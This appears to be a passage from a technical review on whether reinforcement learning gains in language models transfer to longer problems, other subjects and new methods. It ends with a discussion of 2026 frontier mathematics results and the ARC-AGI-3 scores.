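One way around the problem is to keep each piece of work short. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with GRPO on short tasks only, both by itself and inside a harness. The harness is a program that stores the input outside the model and lets the model call itself on parts of it. The plain model often earned more reward on the short tasks, but the model with the harness kept more of its performance on longer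 ones. This suggests that a model can solve a longer problem with skills it learned on short ones if something else breaks the problem up, but it does not show that the model itself learned to work for longer.

### Starting competence in causal reasoning

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each problem gives ten binary variables, which ones influence which, and the probabilities. There are three types of query. An association query asks what observing one variable implies about another. An intervention query asks what would happen if someone set a variable to a certain value. A counterfactual query asks what would have happened if someone had set a variable to a certain value, given what was actually observed.

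Suppose someone sets variable A to 0. Variable B is then 0 with probability 0.83 if C is 0, and with probability 0.22 if C is 1. If C is 0 with probability 0.49, the chance that B is 0 is 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51, or about 0.52. A query gets harder when more variables affect the answer, because the model has to sum over all of them.

The researchers trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on one type of query at a time and tested them on new sets of variables. An answer had to be within 0.01 of the true probabilities to count as correct. The table gives accuracy on the type used in training and excludes queries where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference. The starting scores are for models that wrote out their reasoning.

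| Model | Query | Before training | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Intervention | 16.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| 3B | Association | 7.2 | 26.3 | 36.0 |
| 3B | Counterfactual | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| 7B | Intervention | 51.0 | 90.4 | 58.2 |
| 7B | Association | 18.6 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| 7B | Counterfactual | 7.3 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| 32B | Intervention | 89.4 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| 32B | Association | 58.7 | 78.0 | 48.0 |
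| 32B | Counterfactual | 11.0 | 16.4 | 18.1 |

RLVR beat SFT in all four cases where the starting score was above 18% and lost in all five where it was below 17%. However, nine cases from one task cannot establish a general threshold, and the counterfactual differences are small.

RLVR's advantage over SFT was largest on harder queries. On intervention queries with at most two relevant variables, the 7B model scored above 99% after either kind of training. With three or four relevant variables, it scored 91.6% after RLVR and 13.1% after SFT, and with five or more, it scored 58.6% and 16.4%. After RLVR, the 7B and 32B models also more often summed over one or two variables at a time, which leaves less room for error than writing out one enormous sum.

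In the cases that Lu and colleagues examined, the 3B models mostly stopped calculating after RLVR. They answered without summing over any variables in 19% to 40% of cases before RLVR, depending on the type of query, and in at least 80% afterwards. Their attempts at calculation had rarely succeeded, so reward probably favoured answering directly. This resembles the collapse that Pang and Wang found, except that here the models dropped the better method during training, on the training problems themselves.

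The comparison with SFT has a large flaw because the SFT models learned to give the final probabilities without writing any reasoning, so the experiment changed both the training method and the use of written reasoning. A 32B model without fine-tuning that reasoned in writing beat the fine-tuned 32B model that did not, by about 20 points on intervention and 11 on association. Much of RLVR's lead therefore came from written reasoning. The training sets also contained both easy and hard queries, so the results by number of variables do not show that a model can solve problems harder than those it trained on.

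Training on one type of query and testing on another comes closer to that. In this task, association queries are usually harder than intervention queries, because an observation changes the probabilities of the variables that came before it. When Lu and colleagues trained the 7B model on intervention queries alone, its score on association queries rose from 18.6% to 39.7%, about 54% of the gain from training on association directly. The 32B model's score rose from 58.7% to 74.1%, about 80% of the direct gain. The 7B model trained on association queries scored 87.5% on intervention queries, close to the 90.4% scored by the 7B model trained on intervention directly.

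### Choosing training problems

Gains are most likely to extend to harder instances when the base model already succeeds fairly often with a method that works on problems of any size. Otherwise, training may lead the model to skip the method, as it did with the 3B models. When problems are too hard for the model to earn reward, *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites them in other forms and chooses among these forms as the model improves, so that some attempts succeed.

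A method that works at any size also needs to clearly outperform the alternatives on the training problems. Training should discourage guessing, as the one-answer problems did, while still giving the model practice in everything the harder problems require. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic models also needed training on longer problems to improve much on longer ones. But a wider range of difficulty is not enough by itself, since training on levels 1 to 4 did not improve results on OMEGA's hardest divisor problems. These conditions come from a few tasks, and researchers mostly identified them after seeing the results, so they should be treated as hypotheses rather than rules for predicting how far a gain will extend.

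It is unknown whether strategy collapse happens in larger models. Pang and Wang based their main analysis on one 7-billion-parameter model because the task suited its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% in distribution after training, too low to study a change of strategy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 updates, so they judged that it had too little left to learn. A stronger model may keep deriving on harder problems, or it may still collapse, but only on problems harder than these functions provide.

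To test whether collapse depends on model size, researchers could train small and large models with and without one-answer problems, using harder functions for stronger models so that every model starts with about the same success rate. If the larger models kept using derivation without the one-answer problems, collapse would be mainly a weakness of small models. The causal-reasoning results give some reason to expect this, since the 32B model carried over more of its gain than the 7B model. However, the 32B model also started with a much higher score on the harder queries, so size may not explain the difference.

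## Transfer to other subjects

A model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning only on mathematics may later have to read a contract or answer a medical question. On all three views, the training can help if the new subject requires the same habits, procedures or skills, but none implies that it helps with every subject.

### Released models and single-subject training

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. Most of those starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. The comparison used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The paper calls mathematics and code structured, because solutions follow definite logical steps, and the other subjects unstructured.

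Across 18 models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects used for reinforcement learning and fell by an average of 3.2 points in other subjects. But only ten of the models improved in their training subjects. Excluding the 7B and 14B Absolute Zero models turns the average gain into a loss of 0.2 points and increases the average loss in other subjects to 3.7 points. Those two models started from Qwen2.5-Coder models that scored 0.5% and 5% on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. After training, they scored about 80%. The starting models could probably write such programs but did not format them so that the checker could parse them.

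The averages also count every question equally, so large benchmarks dominate. The 7B Absolute Zero model trained on code, and its accuracy in other subjects fell by 23.3 points, although it improved on six of the nine benchmarks involved. A fall on LegalBench from 61.7% to 17.5% outweighed those gains. (Another table in the paper puts the overall fall at 38.8 points.)

Models trained only on mathematics gained 4.8 points in code, and models trained only on code gained 15.4 in mathematics. Training on either or both lowered accuracy in the unstructured subjects by 0.3 points. Models trained on unstructured material gained 21.4 points in mathematics, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that unstructured reasoning includes the structured kind. The individual scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the gain came largely from other changes to one model. Of the four models trained on chat,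 instructions or finance, only Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B improved much in mathematics, going from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024. It was compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its gain includes the effect of everything the developers did between the two models, and rewards for following instructions are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Hu and colleagues' own training runs avoid this problem. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model, with GRPO on 40,000 problems each.

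| Benchmark | Before training | Mathematics run | Code run | Knowledge run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

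Training on mathematics improved results on most of the code benchmarks, but training on code improved mathematics less reliably. None of the three runs gained significantly overall outside its own subject, and the mathematics and code runs lost accuracy there. Much of that loss comes from FinBench, where scores fell in all three runs, most after training on knowledge questions. Because scores fell whatever the training subject, the cause may be something the runs had in common, such as a change in how the model presents its answers.

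Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the main mathematics run scored 87.1% on MATH500 after its single epoch, while a second run, which continued to two epochs, scored 72.6% after its first. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics produced a statistically significant gain of 1.4 points in other subjects. The ICLR 2026 version of *Breaking Barriers* concludes that gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish, which fits these results better than a claim that they never carry over.

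To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues had one language model solve problems from every benchmark and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They compared the mix of labels using the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. The small divergence between mathematics and code fits the transfer between them. But the table shows that mathematics training helps no more than code training with knowledge questions, although the divergences suggest it should.

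### Does imitation transfer less?

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning to transfer better than SFT. They usually cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them with different rules or images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on these tests than those trained with SFT. But the tests were variants of the training tasks, so the result gives little evidence of whether training on a card game would help with medicine.

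Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested the claim across subjects. They evaluated more than 20 released reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, code, planning and medical questions) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. For each group of benchmarks they averaged the relative gains, where a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%. Their Transferability Index is

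TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

If mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and scores in the other group rise by 10%, the index is 20. A negative value means that scores in the other group fell while mathematics scores rose. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher values than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, many of which had negative values on the tasks that need little reasoning.

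The released models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained the pretrained-only model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. GRPO rewarded the model for correct final answers, while SFT trained it to imitate correct solutions that Qwen3-32B had written with or without long reasoning. The averages below come from the published benchmark scores.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
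|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning did best in every column, but the index doesn't reliably show by how much. Scores on the planning benchmark ACPBench rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 70% after all three kinds of training, a relative gain of more than 500% that outweighs the other benchmarks in its group. The model trained on short solutions got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, mainly because its mathematics gain, the denominator, was so small. For the other two models, applying the formula to the published scores gives about 84 for GRPO and 86 for SFT, although the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. The individual scores do show an advantage for reinforcement learning, even though the index can hide it. Without ACPBench, other reasoning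 improved by 26% on average after GRPO and got about 1% worse after SFT with long reasoning.

SFT's losses may look worse than they are. On HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about whether a text contains invented facts, the model trained on long reasoning fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, far below chance. It had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Huan and colleagues' comparison of token probabilities supports this reading. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model inserted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", habits from its mathematics training. GRPO changed the model much less, with a divergence from the base model of 0.019 on instruction-following prompts, compared with 0.283 after SFT on short solutions. On tasks that need little reasoning, however, internal activations shifted by nearly the same amount after GRPO (36.9) and after SFT with long reasoning (38.2).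 The size of this shift therefore cannot explain why the GRPO model improved and the SFT model collapsed.

In this experiment, SFT trained the model on another model's answers, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own. SFT on the model's own correct answers would show whether the reward matters or only the source of the answers.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

RLHF and RLVR usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so comparing a chat model with a mathematics model cannot show which difference matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, with PPO on 5,000 prompts in every run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects collected from the web, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from checking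 the response against a known answer or from a reward model that scored it without using a known answer.

AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard compares answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
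| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training prompts and reward mattered for conversation but made little difference for mathematics and code. Training on chat prompts with a reward model was nearly as good for MATH500 as training on mathematics, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points when the training prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 when they were web questions. The gain was presumably smaller with mathematics prompts because correct answers to competition problems vary less in quality.

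One explanation for the mathematics gain is that the reward model gives higher scores to sound reasoning. Another is that the base model could already do the mathematics and needed little training to show it. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts, the model already scored 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, while its AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.8% and kept rising as the researchers added prompts. The training seems more likely to have brought out an existing ability than to have taught mathematics. Random rewards were enough to improve an earlier Qwen model, so training on chat prompts with random rewards would help to distinguish the two explanations.

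Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, improved only from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH500 after mathematics training and to 47.2% after chat training. On AlpacaEval 2, mathematics training with an answer check raised its score from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. Qwen's much larger conversational gain from RLVR therefore probably came mostly from learning to behave like an assistant. A quarter of Qwen's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit before training, but only 3% did after RLVR on mathematics.

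The reward model's advantage in conversation is unlikely to come only from a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. When Yin and colleagues adjusted Arena-Hard scores for both, chat training still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for RLVR on mathematics. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores on AlpacaEval 2 but still ranked chat training (21.9%) above RLVR (8.9%). Both judges are language models, though, and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

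### From puzzles to hard mathematics

The opposite design removes the target subject from training altogether. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an instruction-tuned model with no earlier reinforcement learning, and trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics. In one of these, Bridges, the player joins numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number.

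The model could not solve any of the puzzles at first, so the researchers began with SFT on correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares probabilities for whole answers instead of single tokens, and gave extra reward for partly correct boards. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each.

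Maniparambil and colleagues trained a small classifier to find out what had transferred. It labelled each passage of reasoning as one of nine moves, including calculating, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test) and backtracking (rejecting an approach and going back). The last three columns give averages per answer on OlymMATH-Hard. A run is an unbroken series of passages that set up, calculate or check.

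| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | Hypotheses | Backtracks | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzles | 1.5 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Puzzle SFT | 2.7 | 23.0 | 73.1 | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| SFT, then GSPO | 2.8 | 29.0 | 75.4 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| SFT, then GSPO with bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 76.7 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

SFT produced most of the transfer on AIME 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation only memorises. It also changed how the model reasoned about mathematics. Checking rose from 0.1 to 4.0 passages per answer, and hypothesising and backtracking, which had been almost absent, also increased. Since the teacher was a strong general reasoning model, the student may have copied habits that the teacher had learned from mathematics.

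GSPO then increased some of these moves and reduced others. Calculation rose from 4.6 to 8.1 passages per answer and checking from 4.0 to 5.6, often in long alternating chains, while hypotheses fell by 70% and backtracks by 80%. On the training puzzles, hypotheses and backtracks each fell by at least 95% within 20 steps as the model solved more puzzles. The researchers attribute this to the small extra reward for trying alternatives once the first approach is usually right. On hard mathematics, the first approach is often wrong, and a model that has stopped backtracking can't abandon it.

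They therefore added a bonus for unusual correct reasoning. For each correct answer, they take the 100 tokens that the SFT model would have found least likely and average their negative log-probabilities. Call this average s. The bonus is

0.1 × (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct answers to the same prompt, and the fraction is limited to between −2 and 2. If three correct answers have s of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6, their bonuses are about −0.12, 0 and +0.12. Wrong answers get none, so strange but useless text earns nothing. Averaging over all tokens would not work because most of a 25,000-token answer is predictable, which leaves the correct answers with almost identical averages.

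With the bonus, backtracking returned to its SFT level and hypothesising returned to about 60% of its SFT level. One problem was to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. In a failed attempt, the model trained without the bonus derived a lower bound of 480, noticed that the conditions for reaching it contradicted one another, and gave 480 anyway. The model trained with the bonus first guessed that the three numbers were equal, which gave 784. It then found that this was not a minimum, went back, and reached the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

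The evidence that the bonus improves performance in mathematics is weaker than the rise from 29% to 36% suggests. Of the 100 problems, 16 were solved only with the bonus and nine only without it. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The researchers also chose the checkpoint that did best on mathematics, and pass@1 barely moved. The proposed mechanism accounts for few of the successes. The model with the bonus gave 24 correct answers on the 16 problems, and only three contained the combinations of hypothesising and backtracking that the researchers had defined as recovery. These combinations were still more common in correct answers than in failed ones, where they appeared in eight of 488.

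The bonus also lowered accuracy in the training subject, Bridges, from 79.5% to 46.0%. All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

### What can pass for transfer

In every one of these experiments, the base model had already been trained on text about the target subject. OLMo had been trained on plenty of mathematics before the puzzles, and Maniparambil and colleagues describe the gain as better search and checking over existing knowledge. The gain still counts as transfer relative to the reinforcement learning prompts, but the same puzzles probably would not help a model that had never been trained on mathematics. This reliance on existing knowledge may also explain why performance in law and medicine improves so little, since more careful checking cannot supply a legal rule that the model has not learned.

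Learning to format answers can raise scores in every subject at once. Yin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base often wrote the characters "\n" in its programs instead of an actual line break. Correcting this before running the code raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. After one epoch of mathematics training, HumanEval scores were 7.3% with an answer check and 73.2% with the reward model. By the fifth epoch, both were around 80%. Anyone who had stopped after one epoch might have concluded that training with the reward model transfers to code, while training with the answer check ruins coding ability.

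Better formatting does not explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues sorted errors on MATH500 into two types, wrong reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly presented answer. Wrong reasoning fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20% in all four trained models they analysed, while presentation errors affected only 1.8% of problems before training.

Longer answers are a bigger worry for the puzzle study. On OlymMATH-Hard, the model wrote about three labelled passages per answer before puzzle SFT and about 20 after. Some of the gain may come just from working for longer, which the model might have learned from long solutions in any subject.

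The starting model also affects the measured transfer. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, so their gains may include general habits such as answering the question and then stopping. Hu and colleagues started their main runs from a distilled model that already had such habits. This difference could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

### A cleaner test

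A clean comparison would change only the training subject. Every run would start from the same instruction-tuned model and use the same optimiser, number of prompts, number of samples and length limit. Each subject would need several runs, because two runs with different random seeds in Yin and colleagues' study differed by 4 points on a science benchmark. The test questions should be newer than the pretraining data, and each benchmark should count equally.

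Two control runs would test the main alternative explanations for a gain in other subjects. One would reward the model only for giving an answer in a readable format, whether or not it was correct. The other would fine-tune the model on its own long answers, without selecting the correct ones. The gain would be good evidence that reasoning had transferred only if it exceeded the gains from both controls.

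The Transferability Index divides by the gain in the training subject, so it depends on how much room that subject had for improvement. A more informative measure would divide by what direct training achieves in the target subject:

(gain on B after training on A) / (gain on B after training on B)

In Yin and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Base, chat training produced 93% of the MATH500 gain from mathematics training, while mathematics training produced 45% of the AlpacaEval 2 gain from chat training. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, mathematics training produced only 17% of the AlpacaEval 2 gain. These percentages are unreliable when training on the target subject produces little gain, as in Hu and colleagues' knowledge run.

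The experiments so far used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and none shows how much reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of subjects helps with a subject the mixture omits. Frontier developers use prompts from nearly every subject, but they could test this by replacing one subject, such as law, with more of the others and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the full mixture.

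## New methods of solution and original results

A model can carry its skills into a new subject and still approach every problem in the way that training rewarded. Transformative generalisation requires it to recognise that the trained method fails and to find a different one. Small models have mostly failed controlled tests of this ability. The evidence about the frontier systems of 2026 comes instead from new proofs and their play in unfamiliar games. These results are far more impressive, but much harder to attribute to reinforcement learning in particular.

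### When the trained method fails

In one of OMEGA's transformative settings, the model trains on finding the roots of polynomials such as

−36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0

By the rational root theorem, any rational root in lowest terms has a numerator that divides 240 and a denominator that divides 36, so a solver can try the candidates one by one. Here 3 works, and dividing by x − 3 leaves a quadratic with roots 5 and −4/9.

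The test problem looks similar:

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

This time the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them is a root. What works is the substitution x = t − 2/t. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

Writing s for t⁵ turns this into s² − 4s − 32 = 0, so s is 8 or −4. Both values lead to the same real root, 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196. (Sun and colleagues describe the result as a quadratic in t², but the algebra gives one in t⁵.)

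Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct typically scored below 20% in the transformative settings. GRPO improved its accuracy on the training problems, but accuracy on the test problems stayed low, often at 0%. Test accuracy improved notably in only one setting, by 10 points. Sun and colleagues read the model's answers in that setting and found that it still used the ordinary method, which works on some of the simpler variants.

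Training made the model worse at transformative matrix-rank problems. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent of one another, so a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. Training raised accuracy on familiar rank problems by 56 points but lowered it on transformative ones by 30 points, from about 70%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the fall, since the model had answered most of these problems correctly before. Sun and colleagues conclude that training can entrench brittle habits instead of encouraging a search for alternatives.

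That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single setting. Ranks are also small whole numbers, so some of the original 70% may have been lucky guesses. Even if the fall is real, the model may still use the better method occasionally, and several hundred attempts per problem could show whether it does.

DELTA includes a similar test in programming. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 300 steps on 6,000 ball-simulation problems from six families, rewarding only programs that passed every test. Around step 200, the pass rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. The trained model did well on problems that combined features from different families, but its pass rate stayed near zero on problems where special starting conditions make a ball's motion exactly periodic, such as bouncing straight up and down.

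Such a case might require a different method. For example, if a ball returns to its starting state every four seconds, its state after 1,000,003 seconds is the same as after three seconds. A program that uses the period can work this out with one division, while a program that simulates every bounce has to handle about 500,000 of them and may accumulate rounding errors.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to discover new invariants, quantities or patterns that stay the same as the ball moves. However, a correct and precise simulator should also handle a ball that bounces straight up and down. Some of the failures may come from numerical errors or badly handled special cases, and the pass rate does not distinguish these from failures to discover an invariant.

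### Whether these tests are too severe

In OMEGA, testing rational roots works on the training polynomials, so training reinforces that method. No training problem rewards the model for switching methods when all the candidate roots fail. Training on a thousand problems from one template would probably have a similar effect on a much larger model.

A fairer test of flexibility would train on a mix of problems that look alike but need different methods, then test on a held-out type that needs another method. DELTA partly did this by training on six families at once, and its transformative score was still near zero. But all six families reward the same general approach of simulating the motion step by step, so DELTA did not really reward switching methods either.

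In another respect the tests are too lenient, because the model may have seen the required method in pretraining. The equation above, for example, is a de Moivre quintic, and the substitution that solves it is centuries old. Even so, failing to drop a recently rewarded method for one the model saw earlier is a weakness.

Model size also matters, because the models tested had 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a larger model may know more methods and be better at noticing when a method has failed. The results from OMEGA and DELTA are therefore good evidence that narrow training does not make small models more inventive, but weak evidence about how broad training affects large models.

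### Open problems under a fixed budget

Unsolved research problems avoid one weakness of these tests, because no text contains a complete solution to copy. But developers announce successes and not failures, and often leave out what the attempts cost, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture. It is also unclear how much human experts guided the work and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

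*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that addresses most of these complaints. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, mainly in number theory and combinatorics, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, for their interest and difficulty, from 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, and no human help.

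An early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which raised its total to 5. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

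| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and none of 56 others in 172 total attempts. With 95% confidence, its average chance of success on those 56 was below about 1.7% per attempt. More attempts therefore helped mostly on a few problems that were already within reach. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls AI breakthroughs in mathematics "real but still fairly uncommon".

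The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

One of these results concerns Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second set's largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number N in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The ratio N/2ⁿ is 0.50 for the first example and 0.44 for the second, and the best construction mathematicians had found gave about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the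 ratio can be made arbitrarily small. The proof builds the sets from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero.

Judging whether this is a new method is harder than judging whether the proof is correct. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to existing techniques may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a new method. In a first look at the repeated solutions, they found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126, while the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. If that assessment holds up, Astra was not simply reproducing one memorised argument for problem 74 or for problem 126.

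Progress since then has been quick. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so it is not comparable with Astra's score under the fixed budget. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased, unnamed model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they form 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, but not the prompts. Knowing the number of problems partly answers the complaint about unreported failures, but 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate, because a family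 is not the same as a problem and OpenAI selected the results.

Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists some prominent exceptions, including a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. These two are poor evidence of what the model does under the fixed procedure.

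About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers can be nearly certain that the conclusions of these proofs follow, provided the Lean statements match the intended ones. Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important. The other 58% have only ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI says some of these may contain errors.

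On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. Three out of 722 is a small share, but the withdrawals came within a day, long before mathematicians could have read the rest. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems too unintelligible to consider for a journal. Experts cannot tell whether a proof they cannot follow contains a new idea, even though it may be correct.

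The novelty of earlier results is in dispute. In August, OpenAI announced ten advances by an internal version of Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones use ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had first said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. The proofs may be entirely correct, but those papers deserve some of the credit for the two results.

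An earlier AI solution also shows signs of originality. Quanta Magazine describes how it used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, other people had used related techniques to solve other important problems. This reuse is better evidence of a new method than the age of the problem, because it shows that the argument was useful beyond the original problem.

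### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests invention on a smaller scale. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, gives a model a series of turn-based games without instructions, and the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Human testers can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one turn to the next. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long sessions. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

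| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by changing two settings. Both columns of the table show the same model, so differences in training cannot explain the gap between them.

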